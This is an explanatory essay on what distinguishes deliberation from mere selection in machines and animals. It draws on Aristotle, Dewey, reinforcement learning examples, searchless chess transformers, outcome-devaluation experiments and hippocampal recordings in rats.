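# Deliberating and choosing: when an AI system tries out its options before it commits

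## What deliberating adds to choosing

Deliberation is thinking about what to do before doing it. It is an old topic in moral philosophy and a newer one in psychology and computer science. Psychologists look at how people weigh a reward now against a reward later. Engineers use the word for programs that work out where their actions would lead before taking any of them. (In law and politics it also means discussion within a group, and *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) uses it that way for language models that talk to each other before they answer. That is a separate subject.)

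Choosing is a broader notion than deliberating. A tossed coin settles which team kicks off, and a trained network receives a chess position and puts out a move. Both are cases of selection, meaning any process that settles on one output among several, whether or not it takes consequences into account. The coin toss takes none into account, but one would have to look inside the network to find out whether it does. In 1922 the American philosopher John Dewey gave an account of what makes selection count as deliberation, and it suits machines surprisingly well. He held that to deliberate is to try out options in thought, where one can take a trial back, before committing to one of them in action.

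### Aristotle: what is open to deliberation

Much of the groundwork is far older than Dewey. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (headed *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance* in one translation), Aristotle asks whether people deliberate about everything. He rules out the eternal truths of geometry, the solstices, droughts, and the luck of finding treasure. He also notes that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. People deliberate only about things they can bring about by their own efforts, and only when there is some doubt, so nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet. A ship's navigator has more to deliberate about than an athletic trainer, because navigation is the less exact art. Another translation, which heads the same book *The Will*, describes the matters people deliberate about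 as those where rules generally hold but nobody can predict the result.

An option is a course of action that the system represents as one it could take, so an available action that it doesn't represent is not an option. For example, if nobody in a burning room knows about the back door, leaving through it is possible but isn't among the options anyone there is considering.

Aristotle's other claim is that we deliberate about means and never about ends. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, but about how. If there are several ways, he asks which is easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks what would bring that about, and he keeps working backwards until he reaches something he can do himself. Aristotle compares this to analysing a geometrical figure in order to construct it, where the last step found in the analysis is the first to be carried out. If a step turns out to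 be impossible, for example because it needs money and there is none, the person drops the plan. Otherwise he can choose to act, and Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our power". Thomas Hobbes later gave a simpler account, in which the will is just the last appetite in deliberation. Aristotle also saw that deliberation has to stop somewhere, since someone who went on deliberating about everything would never finish.

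This settles what deliberation is about and which direction the inquiry takes, but it leaves fairly open what considering a means involves. For example, it leaves open how a navigator finds out that a course is bad without sailing it.

### Dewey's dramatic rehearsal

Dewey (1859–1952) took up that question in a chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He argued against the utilitarians, who in his view treated deliberation as a calculation of future pleasures and pains. Dewey started instead with people who are already active and who mostly act from habit, without thinking.

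Then an old habit and a new impulse pull them in different directions, each strong enough to block the other but not to override it. Dewey insisted that people in this position have too many preferences rather than too few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* adds other causes, such as lacking the means to act or a changed situation in which a habit no longer works. In its example, a woman who has always eaten ice cream without thinking about it discovers that it gives her stomach aches, so she can't simply carry on as before.

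In Dewey's account, activity turns inward when outward action stops. A person tries out each competing tendency in turn, picturing what would happen if she acted on it. Dewey called this "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action". The woman imagines taking pills with her ice cream and wonders about side effects. She imagines the lactose-free kind and wonders what it tastes like. She also imagines giving up ice cream. What she imagines in each case attracts or annoys her, much as it would in reality, and pushes her towards or away from that option. Dewey wrote that we know a road only by what we see as we travel it, and he thought this was as true of imagined roads as of real ones.

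The next step in the account, and the one that matters most for machines, is that an act tried out in imagination can be taken back, while an act actually performed can't be, and its consequences stay. A person can therefore learn that a plan ends in disaster without going through the disaster.

The last step is choice, which for Dewey is the point at which action resumes. He posited no separate faculty that makes the decision. He compares the process to a sea voyage in which a person keeps deliberating while they can imagine rocks and gales on the route, and sails once they can imagine open water. The woman in the example chooses lactose-free ice cream because the pills would be a bother and the substitute tastes just as good.

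Deliberation can end in a bad choice. Dewey noted that one object sometimes grows in the imagination until it crowds out the alternatives, and the choice is then arbitrary, even though the person was imagining throughout. A reasonable choice does justice to each of the conflicting tendencies. The opposite vice is to enjoy reflection so much that one never acts. Dewey also thought that deliberation at its best remakes the aims it began with, whereas Aristotle held that ends are fixed.

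### The four conditions

Without the psychology of habit and impulse, Dewey's account leaves four conditions that a machine could meet or fail to meet. The machine simulates its options, its simulations are counterfactually sound, the trials are reversible, and it commits only after the trials produce results, in a way that depends on those results.

Simulation is the machine counterpart of rehearsal. It needs a world model, an internal part of the system that predicts which state would follow a given action in a given state. The system simulates an option by running the world model forward from that option without performing it.

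The idea of soundness comes from Dewey's remark that deliberation is an experiment in finding out what the possible lines of action "are really like". Someone who imagines taking the pills but leaves out the side effects has rehearsed something but learned nothing about taking them. A simulation produces a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if the agent took an option, even one it never takes. On Dewey's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a value judgment is also a claim that if one acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow, and one would value them. Dewey wanted people to test these judgments by acting on them. The woman will soon find out how the lactose-free ice cream tastes, but her decision also rests on a claim about the pills that could be false and that she will never check.

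A trial is reversible if it leaves the world and the starting state unchanged and the choice as open as it was before. Dewey says explicitly that rehearsals in thought change no physical facts outside the body. The other two conditions are a natural extension of what he wrote. If trying the first option changes the starting point for the second, the comparison between them is worthless. A trial also must not settle the choice just by having happened, which is roughly what goes wrong when one imagined object crowds out all the others.

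Commitment is the step after which the system has settled on an option and, by default, stops comparing. Until then commitment is suspended, meaning that the system holds back action while it compares options. Dewey speaks of the "temporary suspense" of overt action. Waiting of this kind is easy to recognise, but it isn't enough, because a hiring committee that has privately made up its mind can still sit through every interview. The fourth condition also requires that different results would have led to a different choice.

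Some philosophers reject this working test. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that large language models (the networks behind chatbots) do not deliberate even when they generate several candidate answers, search through alternative paths and pick one according to a score. He regards all of this as statistical selection. In his view, genuine deliberation requires a system to recognise reasons as reasons and endorse a conclusion as its own, which in turn requires states that mean something to the system itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C has no such states, since its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet could therefore agree that a program meets all four conditions and still deny that it deliberated. His main concern is moral responsibility, and we can accept that language models bear none while still wanting a word for the difference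 between a system that checks what an action would lead to and one that doesn't.

It is also doubtful whether Dewey would accept the test. Testa, in *The Imaginative Rehearsal Model* (2017), warns against reading dramatic rehearsal simply as a simulation on an inner screen. Dewey does use the word "screen", but Testa takes imagery in Dewey's account to be part of the control of movement, because an inhibited habit is still preparation for action. On this reading, automatic behaviour also involves some anticipation, so the distinction between habit and deliberation is less sharp than the four conditions suggest. Testa also quotes Dewey's description of deliberation as "dramatic and active rather than mathematic and impersonal". The test keeps Dewey's order of events but not his psychology, and anyone who thinks the psychology was the point will think it leaves out too much.

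A definition from engineering comes closer. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) calls action selection deliberative when the system represents its goals explicitly, generates possible courses of action by predicting their effects, and applies a criterion to pick the best. He contrasts this with reactive selection, in which the system responds immediately to the situation. Molina requires explicit goals, which the four conditions do not mention, and he does not require the predictions to be correct.

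In *What is deliberation, and how does it influence our decisions?*, the psychologists Bulley and Schacter say that deliberation involves thinking about the future and about one's own thinking. The four conditions don't require this. Someone inclined to put off the dentist may foresee weeks of dread and decide to get it over with. She is thinking about her own anticipation, and this changes her choice. Bulley and Schacter also warn against inferring from behaviour whether someone has deliberated. A person who splurges on a better car looks impulsive, but may have thought long and hard about how much she would regret going without.

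### A robot, a box and two ways to move it

Suppose, for example, that a robot has to push a box onto a target. It receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds, and each step subtracts 0.05. It can push the box east from where it stands, or walk round and push from another side. Pushing east jams the box permanently after two steps, and the robot gives up. Walking round gets the box onto the target in six steps.

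The robot comes with a policy, a rule that maps a situation directly to an action or to probabilities of actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of methods by which machines learn from reward, writes this as *a* = π(*z*), where *z* is the agent's internal state and *a* is the action. Policies are often trained neural networks. This one favours pushing east, say, because the direct push worked in most of its training rooms.

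| Option | Probability under the policy | Steps | Result | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push east | 0.7 | 2 | Box jams for good, robot gives up | 0 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.10 |
| Walk round | 0.3 | 6 | Box on target | 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70 |

If the robot always takes the action with the highest probability, it jams the box every time and gets a payoff of −0.10. If it draws an action at random using these probabilities, it jams the box seven times in ten, and its average payoff is 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.14. In both cases, the robot has selected an action. Molina classes trained policies of this kind as reactive models, and points out that the training objective remains only implicit in them. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 don't show what a push is for or how much a jam would lower the payoff.

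Now suppose the robot also has a world model. Molina explains that the field uses this term for both a record of the current state and a model that predicts how that state would change if the agent acted. The robot needs the predictive kind. It starts the model from the present state and enters two pushes east, and the model predicts a jammed box and a total of −0.10. The robot then resets the model to the starting state and tries the walk round, which totals 0.70. It compares the two totals and takes the long way. The robot has learned, without moving the real box, that its policy ranked the wrong option first.

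Each condition matters in that example. If the model wrongly predicts that a jammed box can slide free, the option that jams the box may look better in simulation. If the robot has no model and pushes the real box a couple of times to see what happens, it will learn that the box jams, but too late to use that fact. If it doesn't reset the model between trials, the simulated walk round starts with the box already stuck, and both options look hopeless. And if the program runs both simulations faithfully but sends the policy's first choice to the motors regardless, the simulations have no effect on what the robot does.

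A system may also use a world model in training but not when it acts. Murphy separates planning at decision time from background planning, in which a program generates imaginary experience and trains the policy on it. He describes a family of systems called Dreamer that learn this way. Such a policy may be very good at boxes and still go straight from situation to action.

Researchers have long used the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked squares. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the player can't pull boxes, so many moves are irreversible and a single mistake can make a level unsolvable. In its experiments, every level was new and had four boxes, and the baseline agents without a world model solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps of training. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026)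 also starts from the risk that a sensible-looking push will ruin the puzzle. Its agent, Agima, learned from examples to picture sequences of moves before making them. After this training on puzzles with two boxes, it solved 40% of puzzles with four, although it saw the real board only once every five moves. A planner that produced only actions solved 2%. This large gap does not by itself show which part of the imagining was responsible.

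### The other machine terms

Two options are easy to compare one after the other, but in most problems each choice leads to further choices. If the robot can step in four directions, it has 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to take six steps, and each further step quadruples that number. Tree search explores such branching sequences of simulated actions and compares where they lead. Practical versions explore only a fraction of the branches and focus on those that seem promising, often using a policy to suggest them.

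A language model is a network that continues text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a separate rule then picks one. Keshet lists the common rules, which are to always take the most probable token or to draw one at random, perhaps from a shortlist of the most likely ones. The robot can use its 0.7 and 0.3 in the same two ways, but it picks a push instead of a token. A language model can also control things, since another program can turn its text into commands.

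Some language models write at length before they give a final answer or take an action, and this text is called the reasoning trace. It may look just like Dewey's rehearsal, as if the model raised one plan after another, followed each to its end and dropped it. The resemblance is weak evidence that the model rehearsed its options, because, as Molina notes, language models can produce explanations of this sort that are easy to follow but do not match the process inside the network.

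Behaviour also can't show whether a robot deliberates. A second robot might have a policy that gives walking round a probability of 0.7, and behave just like the deliberating robot in this room, without having a world model or simulating anything. Telling the two apart requires looking inside them, and researchers have two main tools for doing this with a neural network. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A researcher might train a probe on many rooms to tell, before the robot has moved, whether the box would jam if the robot pushed east. If the probe succeeds in rooms it was not trained on, the activations carry that information, though it may have no effect on what the robot does.

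Steering can test whether the network uses what a probe finds. The researcher adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the activations and watches whether the behaviour changes. With the robot, she might add the pattern that goes with "the push east ends in a jam" in a room where that push is safe. If the robot takes the long way round, she has some evidence that the network acts on a prediction of the jam. If it still pushes east, the probe may have found something that the network never uses.

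## Choosing without simulating

A process counts as selection only if it could have produced a different output. Its rule may be fixed or partly random, and it doesn't have to represent the possible outputs before producing one.

### From thermostats to supermarket shelves

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut (2022) uses it as an example of a reaction, since it "adjusts without considering what it might otherwise do". Reactions can look purposeful. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that shoots whatever its camera registers as blue, so its goal might seem to be ridding the world of blue. If a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the room, the robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, with no effect, each time the robot enters. Destroying the projector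 would remove the hologram, but the robot has no rule for doing that.

A machine can also store a score for each action and take the action with the highest score. Suppose that the box robot is in a new room with two targets. Pushing the box east for two steps gets it onto a red target, which pays 1, and pushing it north for two steps gets it onto a green one, which pays 0.4. Each step still costs 0.05, so the totals are 0.90 and 0.30. The robot has no world model. It starts with a score of zero for each push, and after every attempt it moves the score halfway towards the total it received:

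new score = old score + ½ × (total received − old score)

The score for pushing east is 0.45 after one push, 0.675 after two and about 0.79 after three, and it approaches 0.90 with more pushes. The score for north approaches 0.30 in the same way. From then on the robot pushes east. It keeps nothing from its visits to the red target except the score for one action.

This is a very small case of reinforcement learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained this way are agents because their training depends on the effects of their outputs. He thinks systems that only learn to reproduce the right outputs are not agents. If he is right, this robot is an agent even though it simulates nothing, so something can be an agent without deliberating.

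Random sampling picks an action by chance instead of always taking the one with the highest score. A common method makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(score/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A higher temperature makes lower-scoring actions more likely. With scores of 0.90 and 0.30, the robot pushes east about 77% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.8% of the time at 0.1. Sampling adds variety but gives the robot no information about the consequences of its actions. Language models sample their tokens in much the same way, which is part of why Keshet denies that they choose.

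Sometimes there is also no reason to rank the options. In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes them in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when the act "is determined by the differences in one's preferences". They pick when they take an option without preferring it to the others. The paper's standard example is a supermarket shelf of identical soup cans.

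The old version of the problem is Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good bales of hay and has no reason to go to either. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, traces it back to al-Ghazali's man between two equally tempting dates and reviews attempts to explain it away. Leibniz thought that small, unnoticed perceptions always favor one option. The political theorist Jon Elster suggested that one option might attract attention. Champagne replies that adding a hidden cause turns picking back into choosing, and he suspects that people have a separate power to pick.

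Software doesn't seem to need that power. When two options have the same score, a program may take whichever comes first in its list. The order of the list causes the result, but it isn't a preference, so by the 1977 definition the program has still picked. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from holding a formal lottery such as a coin toss.

Being unable to compare two options is also different from finding them equally good. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that someone who always chooses at random between options she can't compare may lose money, but she loses nothing by choosing at random between equally good ones. For example, she might be unable to rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo, and still be unable to if the Lisbon job paid €50 less. If she tosses a coin at every offer, she may move from Lisbon to Oslo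 and then back to Lisbon for €50 less.

Picking can still follow deliberation. Someone can work through two plans in detail, find that they come out equal, and pick one. The four conditions allow this, because a different result would have led to a different choice.

### Drescher's two kinds of machinery

In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) contrasts situation-action machinery with prediction-value machinery. Situation-action machinery connects circumstances directly to behaviour, as in "when the box is here, push east". Prediction-value machinery keeps what each action would lead to separate from how good that would be, and uses both to choose the action. The thermostat is situation-action machinery. The robot with stored scores probably is too, because its values are attached to its actions and not to any outcome it predicts.

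Drescher uses the word "choice" only for the predictive kind. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he imagines an agent in a computer-generated world with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent works out that going one way would get it the fruit and going the other would make it fall, so it goes towards the fruit. It never goes over the cliff because it worked out what would happen if it did.

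Drescher argues that an agent can choose even if its program fixed the outcome in advance. In a passage Clark quotes in his review of *Good and Real*, he compares denying this to saying that a motor exerts no force because its motion was predetermined. Choosing is a process, and it still takes place when its outcome is predetermined. If determinism ruled out deliberation, there would be no point in looking for it inside most programs, since they are deterministic or could easily be made so.

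His definition is close to the four conditions but somewhat looser. It requires the agent to examine claims about what would be true if it acted, but those claims could come from a list somebody else wrote. The four conditions require the system to produce the claims by running a world model.

Separating predictions from values is useful because either can change without the other. If fruit becomes worthless, a prediction-value machine needs only one new value, since its predictions about where to find fruit still hold. A situation-action machine needs a new rule for every situation in which the old rules led to fruit.

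### Sourbut's proposal, promotion and action

For Sourbut, deliberation instead consists of proposing candidates, promoting or demoting them by some criterion, and acting on the result. He calls it a reaction when there is only one candidate and so nothing to compare. The thermostat reacts, and so does a network that generates a single picture on request. If a person looks through twenty such pictures and keeps the best, the person and the network together deliberate.

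Under this scheme, the robot with stored scores deliberates. Its designers wrote in the candidates (east and north), training supplied the scores, and a fixed line of code picks the candidate with the higher score. Sourbut says that reinforcement learners with a fixed list of actions fit the scheme "in a very basic way", and adds that one could say something similar about a program that sorts photographs into categories.

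The four conditions exclude the robot at the first step. It compares two numbers without predicting where the box would go, so it has tried out neither option. Its scores summarise past attempts. A defender of Sourbut could fairly reply that a score of 0.90 is a claim about consequences, since it amounts to "pushing east would bring in about 0.90", and that claim may well be true. But the robot can't break the number down into the red target, the target's reward and the penalty for two steps, so it can't correct the total when one of those changes.

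The definitions can disagree sharply when actions are continuous. Suppose one network scores 21 fixed steering angles for a car and picks the best, while another samples an angle from a learned distribution. Sourbut classes the first as deliberation and, in a footnote, the second as a learned reaction. But both can fail the four conditions, because neither needs to predict where the car would end up.

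Sourbut's definition also covers natural selection and climbing plants. Natural selection proposes variations and promotes those that survive. Climbing plants send out tendrils, test what they touch and grow where there is support and light. The third condition, reversibility, rules out both because their trials are real and can't be undone. An organism with a bad mutation dies of it, and a plant can't recover the growth it put into a useless tendril.

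The wide definition is useful for finding the source of a system's strength. Sourbut compares natural selection with gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Gradient descent is a reaction because it proposes only one adjustment at a time, yet it can match natural selection with far fewer resources because each proposal is so good that it hardly needs checking. An engineer with a weak system can therefore ask whether it generates poor candidates or judges them badly. The four conditions are better for determining whether a system can recognize a bad option without first having had a bad result from that option or a similar one. This ability matters most where a single mistake does serious damage.

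### Spoiling the outcome

A stored score and a prediction lead to different behaviour if the outcome changes and the training doesn't. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used this to study rats in the early 1980s. A rat first learned to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter made the food unattractive by following it with an injection that caused nausea. Finally, the experimenter brought back the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and counted the presses.

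If the rat presses less, its pressing depended on what the food is worth to it now. If it presses as much as before, psychologists call the pressing a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) describes the first kind of action as done with the goal in memory and the second as more automatic, and says that repetition can turn the first into the second. But according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that animals still responded to a change in the food's value after extensive training.

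Researchers can make a food less appealing to an animal without making it nauseous. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. They could fill up on that flavour for 45 minutes before one test, and on a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other. General fullness can't explain the difference, since each mouse took both tests and ate about as much before each.

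*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013) shows why it is important to withhold the food during the test. Rats that had learned to associate the food with nausea pressed the lever as much as other rats while it delivered nothing. When the food returned, untreated rats in this group cut back, which the study attributes to direct punishment of the habit. A test with food would therefore have made a habit look like foresight. The same rats visited the food tray less often even before the food returned, which confirmed that the food had lost its appeal. One animal can therefore pass the test with one behaviour and fail it with another.

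The engineers can give the box robot the same test. They put the box on the red target by hand several times and give the robot −1 each time. The robot pushes nothing, so the formula never updates its score for pushing east. Then the engineers return the box to its starting place, turn off all learning and let the robot act.

| Option | Stored score | Total from simulation, with the new value |
|---|---|---|
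| Push east to red | 0.90 | −1 − 0.10 = −1.10 |
| Push north to green | 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |

The robot with stored scores pushes east, while a robot with a world model and a separate record of each target's reward pushes north. The two behaved identically before the change, so the test reveals a difference that ordinary observation could not. A push north is good evidence against the simplest stored-score explanation.

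A machine can pass the test without simulating its options when it chooses. The robot's software might replay imaginary pushes in the background after the reward is spoiled but before the test, and update the stored scores. During the test, the robot would then only have to look up a score. Or engineers might have trained a policy on thousands of different sets of reward values, with the current set given as part of its input. That policy could learn to go straight from "red is worth −1" to "push north" without predicting where the box will travel. A language model that reads in its instructions that red is now bad could also choose without making such a prediction.

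A machine can also fail when its simulation is correct. Its world model may correctly predict that the box will land on red, but a separate network, trained before the change, may still give that result its outdated value of 1. The experimenter therefore needs independent evidence, like the visits to the food tray, that the new value has reached the part of the system that rates results.

Reducing an outcome's value also leaves the route to it unchanged. A robot could therefore pass the test by storing a note that pushing east ends on red and combining it with red's current value. If the engineers then put up a wall halfway and updated the robot's map, the note would still list red as the result, whereas a world model that used the new map step by step would predict a jam. Passing the original test therefore shows that behaviour depends on the current value of an outcome, but not how the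 machine connects the action to that outcome.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Conventional chess engines search through enormous numbers of continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a chess player that chooses its moves without this search. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers in 16 layers.

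The training data came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, had 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning. This produced about 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine some 8,864 days. The network was trained to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. It spreads its probability over 128 equal bands between 0 and 100% instead of outputting a single percentage.

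To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, averages over the bands to get one expected score per move, and takes the highest:

move played = the legal move *a* with the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the position and *Q* is the expected score. The box robot used the same rule with its two numbers, but here a network computes the scores, so the program can score positions that nobody has stored. The program never generates the position after the move or considers the opponent's reply. Under Sourbut's scheme, this would be basic deliberation, since the program scores a list of candidates.

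In fast games against humans on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also completely solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data and almost every full game soon reaches a position no one has seen. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. In Ruoss and colleagues' engine tournament, it finished about 410 rating points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from. With a gap that large, the weaker player can expect to score less than a tenth of the available points in games between the two.

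The title's phrase "amortized planning" fits quite well. Stockfish searched in advance, and training compressed the results into a network that picks a move at once. A strong move is therefore evidence that something considered the consequences at some point, but not necessarily that the player did, or that it happened during the game.

The network may have learned to look ahead somewhere within its 16 layers. Neither its rating nor the absence of a search program around it shows whether it did. Endgame tables are a clearer example of choosing without simulating. Programmers have worked out and stored the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, apart from a few technicalities such as castling. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays those endings perfectly without simulating anything.

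Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that comes closer to deliberating. It scores positions instead of moves, so before choosing, the program has to apply each legal move to a copy of the board and have the network rate the result. This simulates one move ahead, using the rules of chess as a perfect world model. The paper describes all its players as searchless, but this version minimally meets the four conditions for deliberating, while the 2895 player, as designed, does not.

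Later work has continued with both approaches. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another searchless network, with the newer Stockfish 17 as its teacher, and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of position. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists searchless networks as a separate family of engine, but it reports the highest ratings for programs that search. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero 3444, on a different scale from Lichess's.

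Bad judgement doesn't show that a system failed to deliberate, either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its advantage at +7, where +3 already means a better than 99% chance of winning. The game was a draw. An engine can therefore simulate on a huge scale and still be wrong about the outcome. Leela also searches, so the draw isn't evidence in favour of playing without search.

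Outcome devaluation would reveal more about the 2895 player than its rating does. Suppose the rules changed so that whoever gives checkmate loses. Without retraining, the network would still give high scores to moves that force mate, because its input doesn't include the rule change. If programmers reversed the value of checkmate in an engine that searches, the engine would avoid any mate it could reach within its search. But it too would play badly further from the end of the game, because its evaluations of quiet positions would still come from ordinary chess.

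## Simulating an option

A simulation of an option represents a particular action the system could take. It computes the states along the way in order, each from the one before. It can be wrong about those states, and it has no connection to the muscles or motors that would perform the action. The box robot's imagined push east into the jam had all these features.

A simulation has to be capable of being wrong, because a run is about the box only if the real box could behave in a way that would make the run mistaken. The pattern on a screensaver also passes through one state after another, but nothing that happens in the room could make it mistaken. A chess program that applies the rules to a copy of the board may never err in practice, but it still counts as simulating the move, because a bug could make it produce a position that the move doesn't lead to.

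A stored value, such as the robot's score of 0.90 for pushing east, isn't a simulation because it contains no states. A one-step prediction is the smallest case of simulation. It contains only the state right after the action, and to look further ahead the system has to feed that state back into the model and predict again. One step is enough only when everything that matters happens in that step. The box jams on the second push, so a robot that predicted only the first would miss the problem. Many one-step predictions aren't about options. For example, a robot may predict what its wheel sensors will read a tenth of a second from now so that it can correct for slipping, but that prediction concerns a movement it is already making.

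A memory replayed for learning is harder to distinguish from a simulation. Suppose the robot spends the night rerunning the day's pushes to adjust its stored scores. Like a simulation, the reruns pass through intermediate states without moving anything. But the robot has no pending choice, and the reruns cover what it did rather than what it could do next. An engineer can see this difference in the program, but someone recording from a brain sees only the sequence and has to infer its purpose from its timing and effects.

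A system can also have a world model without simulating any options. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now use "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. A video generator that continues a clip of a kitchen simulates an option only if its input includes an action the system could take.

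### Rats at a fork

A rat at a fork in a maze often stops and turns its head towards one path and then the other before choosing. In the 1930s the psychologist Karl Muenzinger called this vicarious trial and error (VTE), a name that suggests the rat is trying the paths without walking down them. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, recount that Edward Tolman later found rats did this more while learning to tell a black curtain from a white one than after they had learned. Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues (2021), in *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, found similar behaviour in people. Their volunteers walked round a virtual track where they could wait for short videos or sweets, and they paused and turned more when the wait was close to the longest they would usually accept.

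But a rat that looks down two paths may be doing so without simulating either choice, so neuroscientists have searched for more specific evidence in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in both memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Once researchers have recorded which cells fire where as the rat runs about, they can infer a location from the firing. This location is usually close to where the rat is.

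In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded neural activity in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, while rats ran through mazes with T-shaped junctions. As a rat made its decision, the location reconstructed from this activity swept ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. The sweeps traced coherent paths and went ahead of the rat more than behind it. Bett and colleagues add that the sweeps occurred at the junction where a wrong turn had the worst consequences, while the rat was looking back and forth.

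This closely resembles Dewey's rehearsal, and other findings are consistent with it. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) report that researchers can measure expectations of reward in another brain region, the ventral striatum, during the sweeps. They also note that VTE is common early in learning, fades as the route becomes habitual, and can return when the task changes.

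Pezzulo and colleagues built an artificial rat to explain this pattern. It chose among whole plans, such as "go right" or "look ahead, then go right", and scored each by the reward it expected plus the information it expected to gain. It looked ahead in early trials, stopped once it was confident where the food was, and started again when the food moved. So the pattern makes sense if looking ahead is useful to an animal but takes time. However, the researchers built looking ahead into the model, so it can't show that real rats look ahead for this reason.

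The sweeps can occur without the head movements. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, analysed 1,756 cells from 12 rats in a maze with a central stem that split into a left and a right arm. To earn food, the rats had to choose the correct arm with no external cue. As a rat ran up the stem, cells for the two arms could fire in strict alternation, switching arms with each cycle of a brain rhythm that lasted about 125 milliseconds per cycle. The first half of each cycle tended to represent where the rat was, and the second half where it might go.

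Kay and colleagues then reconstructed locations from all the recorded cells together and found 141 stretches in which the reconstructed location alternated between the arms for at least four cycles in a row. They tested each stretch against chance by shuffling the order of the cycles, and 93 passed. Single cells also skipped cycles more often when the rat was approaching the fork than when it was returning from it, which suggests a link to the coming choice.

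These recordings match most of the definition. Each sweep represents a path the rat could take, and the represented location moves away from the animal within about a tenth of a second. The rat keeps moving up the stem while its cells represent the left arm, so the activity isn't controlling its current movement. It's less clear whether the rat computes each place from the one before or recalls a path it has run many times, since both could produce the same sequence.

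The recordings don't show that the rat's choice depends on the sweeps. In Kay and colleagues' data, the arm that the cells represented did not reliably predict the arm the rat took. The sweeps could still contribute to the choice, because an animal that compares two options fairly should represent both, whichever it ends up choosing. But the recordings could look the same if the hippocampus simply cycled through the available paths whenever a rat ran towards a fork, while some other part of the brain made the decision.

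### Damaging the hippocampus

Bett and colleagues tested what the hippocampus contributes by damaging it in rats. They first trained the rats on a maze with two successive forks and four goal boxes, one of which held pieces of chocolate cereal. Once a rat had found the cereal, the food stayed in that box for nine more trials and then moved. Six rats then received injections of a toxin that destroyed on average 60.2% of the cell layers in the hippocampus (81.7% in the upper part, where most of the recordings come from). Five others had sham operations. When the rats returned to the maze for 16 sessions, they now had to jump a 14-centimetre gap to reach a box, so mistakes took more effort.

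The damaged rats made more errors both before and after finding the food, though they still did better than chance. Averaged over all the sessions, they showed about as much VTE as the sham-operated rats. But the sham-operated rats did it more while they were still searching than after they had found the food, when they often ran straight to the right box. The damaged rats did it at a similarly low rate throughout. On a second task, where the food was always behind a curtain of a certain colour, the damage affected neither accuracy nor VTE.

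The difference in timing is suggestive but comes from very few animals. Bett and colleagues tested each group separately and found a significant effect in the group of five but none in the group of six. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the groups. They also caution that the rats learned the maze before surgery and the curtains after it, so the contrast between the tasks may have more than one cause.

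VTE and sweeps can occur without each other. Rats with badly damaged hippocampi still look back and forth, and Kay and colleagues' rats showed alternating sweeps while running without looking back and forth. Experimenters therefore can't count simulations by counting head turns.

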